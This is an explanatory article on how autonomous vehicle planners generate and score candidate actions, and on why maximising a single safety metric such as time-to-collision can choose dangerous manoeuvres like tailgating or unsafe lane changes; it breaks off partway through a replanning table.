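# How autonomous vehicles use safety metrics to choose actions, and what goes wrong when one metric is maximised

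## How does an autonomous vehicle choose between possible actions?

An autonomous vehicle uses cameras, radar, laser scanners and software to drive itself for all or part of a journey. The planner is the part of the software that decides where the vehicle goes over the next few seconds. Engineers call the vehicle whose decision they are describing the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. Planners commonly generate a set of manoeuvres or short trajectories, called candidate actions, then predict the outcome of each, score them, and send the best-scoring one to the steering, throttle and brakes.

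That score has to account for safety, but crashes are too rare for a planner to learn the risk of each action by counting them. The planner can instead compute whether the ego vehicle is heading into a conflict, a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or course, and how much room remains. A safety metric is a number calculated from the traffic situation and used as a proxy for how close that situation is to a crash. The best-known metric is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course.

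An obvious rule is to choose the action with the best value on the safety metric. This may not produce safe driving, because the metric is only a proxy for safety, and an action can score well without being safe.

### One turn of the cycle

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes the core of most planners as two stages, a proposer that generates several trajectories and a scoring mechanism that selects one. A full cycle has a few more steps around those two. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents PDM-Closed, a planner simple enough to follow from end to end. PDM-Closed was built for nuPlan, a simulator that reconstructs traffic scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

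The cycle begins with perception, which means finding out what is on the road, where it is and how fast it is moving. In nuPlan this step is unnecessary because the simulator supplies the exact position and speed of every object. A vehicle on a real street has to work these out from its sensors and will sometimes get them wrong.

PDM-Closed then predicts where every other road user will be over the next 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, by assuming that each keeps its present velocity. This very crude forecast leaves out a driver who brakes, a pedestrian who turns back, and any reaction to what the ego vehicle does.

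The planner then generates its candidates. It takes five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) and three positions across the lane (the centreline and one metre to either side), which makes 15 proposals, each 4 seconds long. For each target speed an older formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration from moment to moment:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

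Here a is the acceleration limit, v the present speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and d the safety margin, while δ controls how sharply the acceleration fades as the vehicle nears its target speed. On an open road the last term is close to zero and the vehicle speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards d, the last term grows and the vehicle brakes. Dauner and colleagues first tried a single target speed, but the vehicle drove too aggressively in some scenes and too slowly in others, so they ran the formula with five target speeds and chose among the results.

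PDM-Closed then simulates each proposal, because a vehicle never follows a planned path exactly. It uses a model of the steering and speed controller and a simplified model of the vehicle's motion to predict the path the vehicle would really take, and it scores that path. The score rewards obeying traffic rules, making progress and giving a comfortable ride. The planner selects the proposal with the highest score, unless that proposal would end in a collision within 2 seconds, in which case the planner discards it and applies emergency braking.

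The vehicle then drives only the first part of the chosen plan. nuPlan's controller uses at most the first 2 seconds of a trajectory, and the planner soon replaces the rest using newer information. Each planning pass takes 91 milliseconds, fast enough for about ten decisions a second.

In closed-loop tests, simulations in which the vehicle's actions affect what it encounters next, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic reacted to it and 93 when it did not. The best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, respectively. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of this lead to their planner choosing trajectories with a formula that closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to score them.

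Newer research planners and commercial systems use the same basic design. SPDM, a successor described in *Driving is a Game* (2025), adds candidates that move into neighbouring lanes but still simulates, scores and selects. Autoware, an open-source driving system, separates the generator from the selector in its *Detailed architectural interface*, and the generator can be anything from classical robotics code to a proprietary black-box network. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes the trucking company Aurora's driving software in nearly the same terms. It proposes actions, ranks them, starts to follow the best one, reads its sensors again and repeats, many times per second. May Mobility, which runs a ride service, advertises on its home page that it weighs about 1,000 possible futures every second, but that figure does not show how much those futures differ from one another.

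### Three options at a junction

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has a simple, undated worked example of this choice. A car is 4 seconds from the middle of a junction, and a truck is oncoming. The car can accelerate (within 2 seconds), keep its speed, or stop (within 3 seconds). Each option has a safety value and a performance value, both between 0 and 1. If there is also a motorbike behind the truck, where the car's sensors cannot pick it out, stopping is the only option that is still safe.

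The table below illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers, not York's. The combined score is the unweighted average of safety and performance.

| Option | Performance | Safety, truck only | Combined | Safety, truck and motorbike | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Keep speed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Stop | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

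With only the truck present, accelerating scores highest by a comfortable margin. With the motorbike included, stopping scores highest, but by only 0.05 over an action whose safety value indicates that it is nearly certain to go badly. If the motorbike is missing from the planner's data, the planner uses the truck-only scores and accelerates, even though the scoring step has worked correctly.

When the car brakes also matters. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second and the middle of the junction is 40 metres away. Braking to a standstill in 3 seconds takes 15 metres, so the car stops 25 metres short of the middle. If the planner waits 2.5 seconds before braking, the same manoeuvre stops the car in the middle of the junction, where it is not safe to stop. Frequent replanning lets a vehicle react to a motorbike that comes into view late, but only by choosing from the manoeuvres still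 available.

### Metric, objective and constraint

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines a criticality metric as a function that takes a traffic scene at a given moment and returns a value on a fixed scale for some aspect of the scene's criticality. Criticality here means the combined risk to those involved if the situation continues. According to the paper, most metrics cover only some of the factors that make a scene dangerous. Two of the uses it lists for metrics inside a vehicle bear directly on choosing an action. The planner can include a metric in what it optimises, or a monitor can use one to watch the vehicle's state and trigger a response such as an evasive manoeuvre.

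An objective is a quantity that the planner tries to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a limit that an action must satisfy to be allowed. The same safety value can be used as either, and in the junction example, which one it is used as changes what the car does.

If safety is the sole objective, the car stops in both scenes, since stopping has the highest safety value, 0.9, each time. It stops even when only the truck is present, although accelerating would have been reasonably safe and much quicker. If the objective is a weighted average of safety and performance, the action depends on the weights. With the motorbike present, the car stops only if safety has more than about 47 per cent of the weight. Below that, it accelerates despite the danger because the gain in performance outweighs the loss in safety. If performance is the objective and safety is a constraint, say a minimum of 0.5,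 the car accelerates past the truck. It still stops for the motorbike, whatever the performance values are.

The constraint looks best in this small case, partly because the threshold has a convenient value. A constraint also doesn't specify what to do when every candidate fails it, and PDM-Closed needs its emergency brake for much the same reason.

Developers combine the two. Aurora applies its simplest constraints before any scoring because, as Bagnell explains, there is no point in proposing a trajectory that a truck could not physically drive. More complex requirements apply at the ranking step, including that the vehicle must not avoid one expected collision by causing another. Bagnell's post does not explain how far ahead the ranking looks for the second collision or whether it counts one between two other vehicles. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*,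 distinguishes rules from judgement. Stopping at a red light is an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times. Whether to take a tight gap when changing lanes on a freeway is a judgement that depends on whether the driver behind is slowing to make room and how near the exit is. Aurora's software learns its preferences for such decisions from expert drivers.

### Planners that learn to drive

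Dauner and colleagues wrote their candidates and scoring rules by hand. Many newer planners are neural networks that output a trajectory directly, some of them from camera images. Developers mostly still use an explicit score with these planners, either to train the network, to pick among its outputs, or both.

Training is the less visible of the two. In reinforcement learning, a network drives in simulation, receives rewards and penalties for what happens, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The chip maker NVIDIA's 2026 guide to training driving networks suggests a starting formula that multiplies progress by 1, a collision by −10 and leaving the road by −5, then subtracts a small amount for distance from the path a human driver took. A collision therefore cancels ten units of progress. The finished network need not calculate this sum on the road, but its driving still reflects the trade-offs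 its developers set for training.

In selection, the vehicle scores possible trajectories as it drives and chooses among them. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, one network proposes a limited set of trajectories, an optimisation routine adds more, and a second network ranks them all. Motional trains the ranking network for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving, according to Hu (2025) in *Technical Speaking*. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a research planner that follows the same two steps, starting from camera images. One part of its network generates trajectories, and another is trained to predict the separate safety and efficiency scores that a reference evaluator would give them.

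Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports using both objectives and constraints. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the vehicle, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. The post also says that the company trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the onboard layer tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The rewards are objectives and the backstop is a constraint. Neither post publishes the weights or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how the software would choose between closely matched options.

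Whether a score is learned or hand-written, it depends on a forecast of what will happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) tested forecasts from world models, which are networks that generate video of how a scene would unfold if the ego vehicle followed a given trajectory. Recorded drives almost always end safely, and the researchers suspected that networks trained on them would predict safe endings even in dangerous scenes. They took 100 dashcam clips of real crashes and started each forecast half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9 and 12 per cent of the cases. In the rest, the other car sometimes vanished or kept pace so that the gap never closed, and sometimes the ego vehicle left its given trajectory. A new model that the researchers trained on both accident videos and routine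 driving predicted the collision in 86 per cent of cases. It also gave somewhat more false alarms, predicting crashes in 8 per cent of uneventful clips from the same accident collection, against 2 per cent for the other two models.

The team then used each model's forecasts to choose between actions, with the same scoring formula throughout. A human drove a research van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, which in some trials came out from behind a parked car. At selected moments the software had to choose between continuing and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the software chose to brake at every one of those moments when it used the new model's forecasts, but at only 30 per cent of them when it used Vista's. Vista's video often showed the dummy staying at a constant distance, so driving on scored well. There were only six trials, and they do not reproduce York's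 motorbike example, because the researchers counted driving on as the correct choice until the dummy began to cross, even when a parked car hid it. The trials therefore test whether a planner reacts to a person who has started to cross, not whether it would slow down for one it cannot yet detect.

Better forecasts would remove some of these errors, but the metric itself might still be misleading. A high value may not mean that the vehicle is far from danger. Choosing the action with the highest value may also shift the danger to somebody else, such as the driver following a car that brakes hard, instead of reducing it. The metric may also leave out relevant factors altogether.

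## What does time-to-collision measure, and what does it miss?

Time-to-collision predates autonomous vehicles by decades. Road-safety researchers traditionally judged junctions by their crash records, which meant waiting until people got hurt. According to Westhofen and colleagues, General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts in 1968. Conflicts happen far more often than crashes, but counting them requires an objective way to tell a near miss from an ordinary encounter. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed a scale for this, with time-to-collision as its unit.

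According to *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026), most safety benchmarks for autonomous driving use time-to-collision (TTC) to assess risk and to guide safe behaviour. Westhofen and colleagues urge great care in applying such metrics to autonomous vehicles, because early researchers of traffic conflicts designed them mainly to analyse how people drive.

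### One vehicle behind another

When one vehicle follows another in the same lane,

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, the vehicle ahead at 15, and the gap is 30 metres. The closing speed is then 5 metres per second, so the TTC is 6 seconds.

The TTC of 6 seconds changes as soon as either driver acts, so it does not predict that a crash will happen. If the ego vehicle slowed to 17 metres per second with the gap still at 30 metres, the TTC would rise to 15 seconds. If the ego vehicle is no faster than the one ahead, the gap never closes, and by convention the TTC is infinite.

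Westhofen and colleagues call time-to-collision a reliable indicator for an emergency braking system on a highway, where the usual danger is hitting the vehicle in front.

### Two paths that cross

At a junction there may be no vehicle ahead, and so no gap to close. The standard ISO 23376, which FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2024) cites as its source, covers this case by dividing the vehicle's distance to the other road user's line of travel by the vehicle's own speed. This gives the time the vehicle will take to reach that line, which is the time to a collision only if the other road user is there at the same moment. The planner has to check that separately.

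*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a two-dimensional TTC that predicts the area each road user will cover and returns the earliest time at which the two areas overlap. The car-following formula is a special case of this calculation, and its values can differ substantially from those of the full version.

Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*, give the simplest version, which treats each vehicle as a circle moving in a straight line at constant speed. Let **p** be the position of one vehicle relative to the other, **v** its relative velocity, and φ the distance between the two centres at which the circles touch. The circles touch when the length of **p** + **v**t equals φ, so the TTC is the smallest positive solution of a quadratic equation:

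TTC = (−**p**·**v** − √z) ÷ |**v**|², where z = (**p**·**v**)² − |**v**|²(|**p**|² − φ²)

If z is negative, the equation has no real solution, the circles never touch, and the TTC is infinite.

The choice of φ can change the TTC from a few seconds to infinity. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a crossing at right angles at 10 metres per second. Their centres are 40 and 45 metres from the crossing point. If both carry on, they collide after about 4.2 seconds. A planner that represents each car as a single point calculates an infinite TTC, because the points pass through the crossing half a second apart. Circles 3 metres across also give infinity, while circles 4 metres across give 4.1 seconds.

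Westhofen and colleagues point out that TTC is infinite in many junction scenes, because even when two vehicles' paths cross, a simple model is very unlikely to predict both vehicles at exactly the same point at the same time. Giving the vehicles a realistic size, dividing the road into cells, or predicting several trajectories for each vehicle helps, but they still advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections and recommend combining several metrics. In Connected Places Catapult's *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles*, Zeyn Saigol, who led the technical work on a vehicle-testing project for the UK Department for Transport, also calls collisions and TTC inadequate as metrics by themselves.

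Even with more accurate geometry, TTC can fail to detect a near miss. If the second car starts 48 metres away instead of 45, the two cars miss each other by less than a fifth of a second, but the TTC is infinite because there is no collision to predict.

The basic formula is also inaccurate for turning vehicles because it extends every path in a straight line. Nick Zinat Matin and colleagues therefore add acceleration, assuming that each driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal. In their simulations and in recorded traffic, this version predicted collision times more accurately than the constant-speed one, especially in turns. It still relies on a guess about what drivers will do, which is wrong when a driver straightens the wheel halfway through a bend.

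### What a long value can hide

On an open road, TTC can favour the more dangerous of two options. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its planner can keep it either 5 metres behind a vehicle also travelling at 20 metres per second or 40 metres behind one travelling at 18 metres per second. The first option has an infinite TTC and the second a TTC of 20 seconds, so a planner that maximises TTC chooses to tailgate.

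Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after a delay. With a gap of 5 metres, the ego vehicle avoids a crash only if it starts braking within a quarter of a second. With a gap of 40 metres, it has about 1.7 seconds, even though it was already closing in on the vehicle ahead. TTC does not capture this difference because it assumes that the vehicle ahead will keep its present speed.

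A variant called enhanced TTC includes the relative deceleration of the two vehicles, but it helps only once the vehicle ahead has started to brake. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022) point out a flaw in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*. If the vehicle ahead would stop before the predicted collision, the formula keeps applying the same deceleration and calculates as if the stopped vehicle were driving backwards.

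TTC also leaves out how severe the crash would be. In the first example, the ego vehicle was 30 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, which gives a TTC of 6 seconds. The TTC would also be 6 seconds if the ego vehicle were 120 metres from a stationary car and closing at 20 metres per second. Crash researchers estimate severity from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, which for two cars of equal mass is half the closing speed. Westhofen and colleagues quote a model by Joksch in which the probability of a death is roughly (delta-v ÷ 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. If nobody brakes, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 26,000 for the first crash and 1 in 100 for the second.

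Measurement error affects long TTC values most, because the formula divides the gap by the closing speed. At a gap of 5 metres, a closing speed of 0.2 metres per second gives a TTC of 25 seconds, and 0.1 metres per second gives 50 seconds. A sensor error of 0.1 metres per second can therefore double an action's score when the danger hasn't changed. TTC also describes only one pair of road users at a time, so the value for the vehicle ahead leaves out the driver behind.

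### Other metrics and what they repair

Time headway is the simplest remedy for the tailgating case:

Time headway = gap ÷ follower's own speed

The 5-metre gap gives a headway of 0.25 seconds and the 40-metre gap gives 2 seconds. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the headway is the longest the follower can wait to brake after the vehicle ahead does and still avoid hitting it. Wang and colleagues describe headway as a measure of potential danger and TTC as a measure of actual danger. Unless the vehicle ahead is reversing, the closing speed cannot exceed the follower's own speed, so headway is never longer than TTC and a short TTC always comes with a short headway. But a short headway can come with a long TTC, since a headway of 2 seconds could mean steady following or a stationary car 2 seconds ahead.

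Required deceleration, also called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, measures how hard the follower must brake. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed,

Required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Required deceleration, which is how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, separates gentle corrections from emergencies that have the same TTC. If the vehicle ahead is braking, its deceleration is added to the required value. Dividing the total by the hardest braking available gives the brake threat number, and a value of 1 or more means that braking alone can no longer prevent the crash.

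Time-to-brake asks a more practical question for a planner, which is how long the vehicle can wait before it has to brake at full force. For two vehicles in one lane at steady speeds, it works out as

Time-to-brake = TTC − closing speed ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

The table compares these metrics in the four situations so far, with maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared.

| Situation (ego vehicle at 20 m/s) | TTC | Time headway | Required deceleration | Time-to-brake |
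|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m behind a vehicle at 15 m/s | 6 s | 1.5 s | 0.42 m/s² | 5.6 s |
| 120 m from a stationary car | 6 s | 6 s | 1.67 m/s² | 4.3 s |
| 40 m behind a vehicle at 18 m/s | 20 s | 2 s | 0.05 m/s² | 19.8 s |
| 5 m behind a vehicle at 20 m/s | infinite | 0.25 s | 0 | infinite |

Only headway shows that the last row is dangerous. Required deceleration and time-to-brake are both calculated from the closing speed, so, like TTC, they miss the danger of a vehicle following close behind another at the same speed. In the second row, though, they add information that TTC lacks. On an icy road where the ego vehicle can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the TTC to the stationary car is still 6 seconds, but the time-to-brake falls from 4.3 seconds to 1 second.

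None of the three deals with the near miss at the crossing. For that, Allen and colleagues introduced post-encroachment time in 1978:

Post-encroachment time = time at which the second road user enters the shared area − time at which the first one leaves it

For the car that started 48 metres away, this gap is about 0.17 seconds, a very close call even though TTC is infinite. An analyst can measure the gap only after both vehicles have passed. A planner needs a forecast, which the predictive version provides by estimating when each road user will reach the crossing point and taking the difference. When speeds are assumed constant, this version is also called time advantage. It gives a value even if the two would not arrive together, but it does not measure speed, so a cyclist and a lorry that clear the crossing by the same margin get the same value.

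Collision probability addresses uncertainty. The planner predicts several possible trajectories for each road user, gives each trajectory a probability, and adds up the combinations that end in a crash:

Collision probability = sum of (probability of ego trajectory × probability of other trajectory), over all pairs that collide

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, with an 80 per cent chance of waiting and a 20 per cent chance of stepping out in front of the vehicle. TTC is calculated at constant velocity, so it is infinite for a pedestrian who is standing still, whereas the collision probability is 0.2 if the vehicle drives on. That probability comes from a prediction model that may be wrong. Collision probability also doesn't measure severity, which needs a separate measure such as delta-v.

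### Tests against crashes and conflicts

Researchers can test whether a metric tracks danger by calculating it for recorded crashes, near-crashes and uneventful driving, and checking whether it separates them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with five metrics on two American datasets in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*. They took 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of driving. They used crashes from the larger SHRP2 study as a second test, without training anything on that data.

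Two of the four metrics, two-dimensional TTC and time advantage, are older. The Emergency Index, from 2025, measures how much evasive deceleration a driver would need. The fourth, GSSM, comes from *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026). It is the score from a neural network trained on ordinary driving to learn how much space road users normally leave each other in a given context. The score is high when the current spacing is unusually tight for that context.

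Li and colleagues built the fifth. Because nobody can say exactly how risky each moment of a drive was, they trained a network on pairs of moments in which one was presumably more dangerous. They ranked later moments in a crash sequence above earlier ones, moments from conflicts above those from normal driving, and moments with an artificially shortened gap above the originals. The network learned a score that reproduces these rankings.

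Each metric then served as an alarm that went off when its score crossed a threshold. Precision in the table is the share of alarms that were correct, at the best threshold that caught at least 90 per cent of dangerous sequences. Warning time is the longest average warning a metric gave while at least 90 per cent of its alarms were correct.

| Metric | 100-Car precision | 100-Car warning time | SHRP2 precision | SHRP2 warning time |
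|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 3.29 s | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 98% | 2.94 s | 76% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency Index | 97% | 3.45 s | 70% | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 97% | 3.49 s | 94% | 2.63 s |
| New learned score | 99% | 4.32 s | 94% | 5.96 s |

On the 100-Car data, the precision of TTC rose to 99 per cent when it had to catch only 80 per cent of the dangerous sequences. Most dangerous sequences evidently produce a short TTC, but some do not, and a threshold loose enough to catch those sets off many false alarms. On SHRP2, precision was zero even at the 80 per cent level, presumably because no threshold caught enough of the crashes. This would happen if TTC stayed infinite in more than a fifth of them.

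The new score clearly gave the earliest warnings, but on SHRP2 its precision was no better than GSSM's. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and they trained the score on crash and near-crash sequences, while the older formulas had no training. The comparison tested only alarms, so it does not establish that a planner would drive more safely by choosing the action with the lowest score, since a planner can steer into situations unlike any in the recorded data.

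The weakness of TTC is more obvious with pedestrians. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics on simulated crash scenarios. When TTC marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99 per cent of the time, but it found only 3 per cent of the pedestrians the researchers had labelled critical. Their own metric works out the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk and the area the vehicle could reach, and gives a warning if the two overlap. It found 45 per cent of the critical pedestrians and was right 96 per cent of the time when it marked one. The labels come from rules rather than observed harm, and one of those rules also uses the area a pedestrian could reach, so the test probably favours the new metric. Even so, TTC gave few false alarms and missed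 many critical cases, much as in the 100-Car data.

### Why a threshold can work where maximising fails

TTC can be useful as a limit but misleading as an objective, because only short values give a clear indication of danger. A TTC of 1 second means that a crash is imminent unless somebody acts. An infinite TTC could mean an empty road, a car 5 metres ahead at the same speed, a near miss at a junction, or a collision that the geometric calculation missed.

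A threshold relies on short TTC values to rule out candidates. If a planner rejects every candidate with a TTC under 3 seconds and treats the rest as equal on this metric, it does not use TTC to rank the 5-metre gap above the 40-metre one, and can choose between them on other grounds. A planner that maximises TTC also compares the long values with each other. This makes it vulnerable to calculation errors, because a candidate wrongly given an infinite TTC beats every candidate whose danger the planner has measured correctly.

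Researchers use TTC in both ways, sometimes in the same paper. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) evaluates planners partly by their average TTC over all time steps and pairs of road users, with a higher average counting as safer, and partly by the number of moments when the TTC is under 3 seconds. The two measures can rank manoeuvres differently. Suppose one manoeuvre has TTCs of 4 and 20 seconds to two other vehicles, and another has TTCs of 1 and 40 seconds. The second has the higher average, 20.5 seconds against 12, although it is the only one with a TTC under 3 seconds.

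Researchers don't agree on where the threshold should be. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of driving scenarios for testing AI systems, classes a TTC below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and one below 1 second as a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It argues that such metrics can reliably rank events by severity but can't reliably estimate the absolute risk of a crash.

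Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the right threshold depends on the situation. Braking can still prevent a crash as long as the TTC exceeds the closing speed divided by twice the maximum deceleration. This minimum is about 0.4 seconds for a closing speed of 5 metres per second on a dry road, and 5 seconds for a closing speed of 20 metres per second on ice. A fixed threshold of 3 seconds is far stricter than necessary in the first case and 2 seconds too late in the second.

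A planner can also use a threshold without making it a hard cut-off. Time-integrated TTC measures how far the TTC falls below the threshold, added up over time. With a threshold of 3 seconds, one second spent at a TTC of 2 adds 1 to the total, and one second at 0.5 adds 2.5. Time spent above the threshold adds nothing. A planner that minimises this total still tries to escape from dangerous situations, but raising a TTC from 20 seconds to infinity does not lower the total.

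Neither version forbids driving 5 metres behind another car at the same speed, because TTC is then infinite and passes every threshold. The planner also needs a minimum headway or a safe distance that allows for sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, such as the one in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.

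## Can the action with the longest time-to-collision create a new conflict?

TTC covers only one pair of road users at a time, so an action that lengthens the TTC to the vehicle ahead can shorten the TTC to a vehicle behind or alongside. Human drivers have the same problem. Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022) point out in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* that a lane change can be an evasive action but can also trigger a conflict with the surrounding vehicles.

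### Four actions on a motorway

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second. A lead car is 30 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, and a follower is 20 metres behind at 26 metres per second. The next lane is empty ahead, but a car in that lane is 12 metres behind the ego vehicle and travelling at 30 metres per second. The planner compares four actions: keeping the current speed, braking hard at 5 metres per second squared, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, and changing lane.

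The planner simulates each action for 1 second, assuming that the other vehicles hold a constant speed and that the lane change is immediate. With hard braking, the ego vehicle slows to 20 metres per second and covers 22.5 metres. The lead car covers 20 metres, so the front gap shrinks to 27.5 metres and then stays constant because the two speeds match. The follower covers 26 metres, which leaves it 16.5 metres behind the ego vehicle and closing at 6 metres per second, a TTC of 2.75 seconds. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

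| Action | TTC to the car ahead | TTC to the car behind | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 5 s | 19 s | 5 s |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | infinite | 2.75 s | 2.75 s |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 8.7 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Change lane | infinite | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |

For a planner that maximises the TTC to the car ahead, hard braking and the lane change tie for best, but they also have the shortest TTC to the rear. Hard braking makes a mild conflict with the follower urgent. The lane change creates a new conflict, because the faster car would otherwise have passed in its own lane.

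A real lane change also takes time. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) calculates separately when a truck enters the new lane and when it has fully left the old one. A car 1.8 metres wide, moving sideways at 1 metre per second between lanes 3.5 metres wide, starts to enter the new lane after 0.85 seconds and has fully left the old one after 2.65 seconds. The faster car reaches the ego vehicle after 2.4 seconds, when the ego vehicle is still partly in both lanes and exposed to traffic in each.

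In the truck study, the truck may change lanes only if it has a safe gap to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane, and to the vehicle ahead in its current lane until it has left that lane. In the motorway example, the rear gap would be only 7.75 metres when the ego vehicle crossed the line. At 30 metres per second, even a time headway of half a second requires 15 metres, so the rule would block the manoeuvre under any reasonable setting.

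### Taking the smallest value over all road users

One fix is for the planner to calculate the TTC to every road user it has detected, find the shortest TTC for each action, and choose the action whose shortest TTC is longest. In the example, this selects gentle braking, whose shortest TTC is 6 seconds. If the planner could choose any braking level, it would brake at about 1.5 metres per second squared, where the front and rear TTC are both 7.3 seconds.

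The calculation needs a two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC), such as Guo and colleagues' version, which takes the shorter of the time to a rear-end collision and the time to a sideswipe. The planner must apply it to the simulated manoeuvre rather than to the present scene, because before the lane change starts, the ego vehicle has no sideways speed and its TTC to the faster car is infinite.

Taking the minimum is only one way to combine the values. *Safe Decision-making for Lane-change of Autonomous Vehicles via Human Demonstration-aided Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network that chooses among five actions every half second, with a reward formula that includes the inverse of the TTC to the car behind. The inverse makes short times count heavily and turns an infinite TTC into zero. Suppose the motorway planner added the inverses for front and rear and chose the action with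 the lowest total. Keeping speed would score 0.25 and gentle braking 0.28, so the planner would now keep its speed. The choice changes because the sum includes the follower 19 seconds away, which the minimum ignores.

### Where the repair fails

A planner that compares actions only by their smallest time-to-collision ignores severity, so it counts a slow rear-end collision the same as hitting a pedestrian. Suppose one action leaves 3 seconds to a pedestrian ahead and 6 seconds to the car behind. Another leaves 8 seconds to the pedestrian and 2.5 seconds to the car behind, which is closing at only 3 metres per second. The smallest values are 3 and 2.5 seconds, so the planner chooses the first action, which is worse for the pedestrian. To avoid this, the planner needs to weight each conflict by how severe the collision would be and who it would harm.

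The calculation also assumes that the follower never reacts. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for 1 second and then holds 20 metres per second, a follower who starts braking at the end of that second needs to decelerate at only 1.1 metres per second squared. One who waits another second needs 1.7. After the lane change, the car behind needs 1.8 metres per second squared with the shorter delay and 6.25 with the longer one, which is more than many cars can manage on a damp road. The two actions differ in risk much more than their TTC values of 2.75 and 1.4 seconds suggest, because an attentive driver can easily respond safely to the hard braking.

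A planner can underestimate the risk of hard braking if it assumes that the drivers behind always react. For example, it could forecast the cars behind with the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that PDM-Closed uses to set its own speed. Each follower in the forecast would then brake promptly, and hard braking would appear to carry almost no risk, even with a distracted driver behind. Estimates of how often drivers fail to respond in time have to come from crash records.

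As with the hidden motorbike at York's junction, the planner cannot count a road user that its sensors miss. If the faster car is hidden behind the follower, the lane change has an infinite TTC to both front and rear, so it beats gentle braking under both the original and the repaired rule. The choice therefore depends on what the planner assumes about space that appears empty. The software in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) fills an empty place behind the ego vehicle with a virtual stationary car at the edge of the perception range, which can never catch up. A more cautious planner would assume a fast car just out of range. If its sensors reached 60 metres back and the assumed car beyond them was doing 35 metres per second, the lane change would have a rear TTC of about 5 seconds, and the planner would choose gentle braking again.

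Replanning adds a problem that does not appear in a single decision. In the same motorway scene, without the lane change, the planner can now also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It chooses again each second while the other cars keep their speeds.

| Second | Chosen action | Smallest TTC | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake gently | 6.0 s | Keep speed, 5.0 s |
| 2 | Keep speed | 5.0 s | Accelerate, 4.4 s |
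| 3 | Keep speed | 4.0 s | Accelerate, 3.8 s |
| 4 | Accelerate | 3.2 s | Keep speed, 3.0 s |
| 5 | Brake gently | 2.7 s | Keep speed, 2.2 s |

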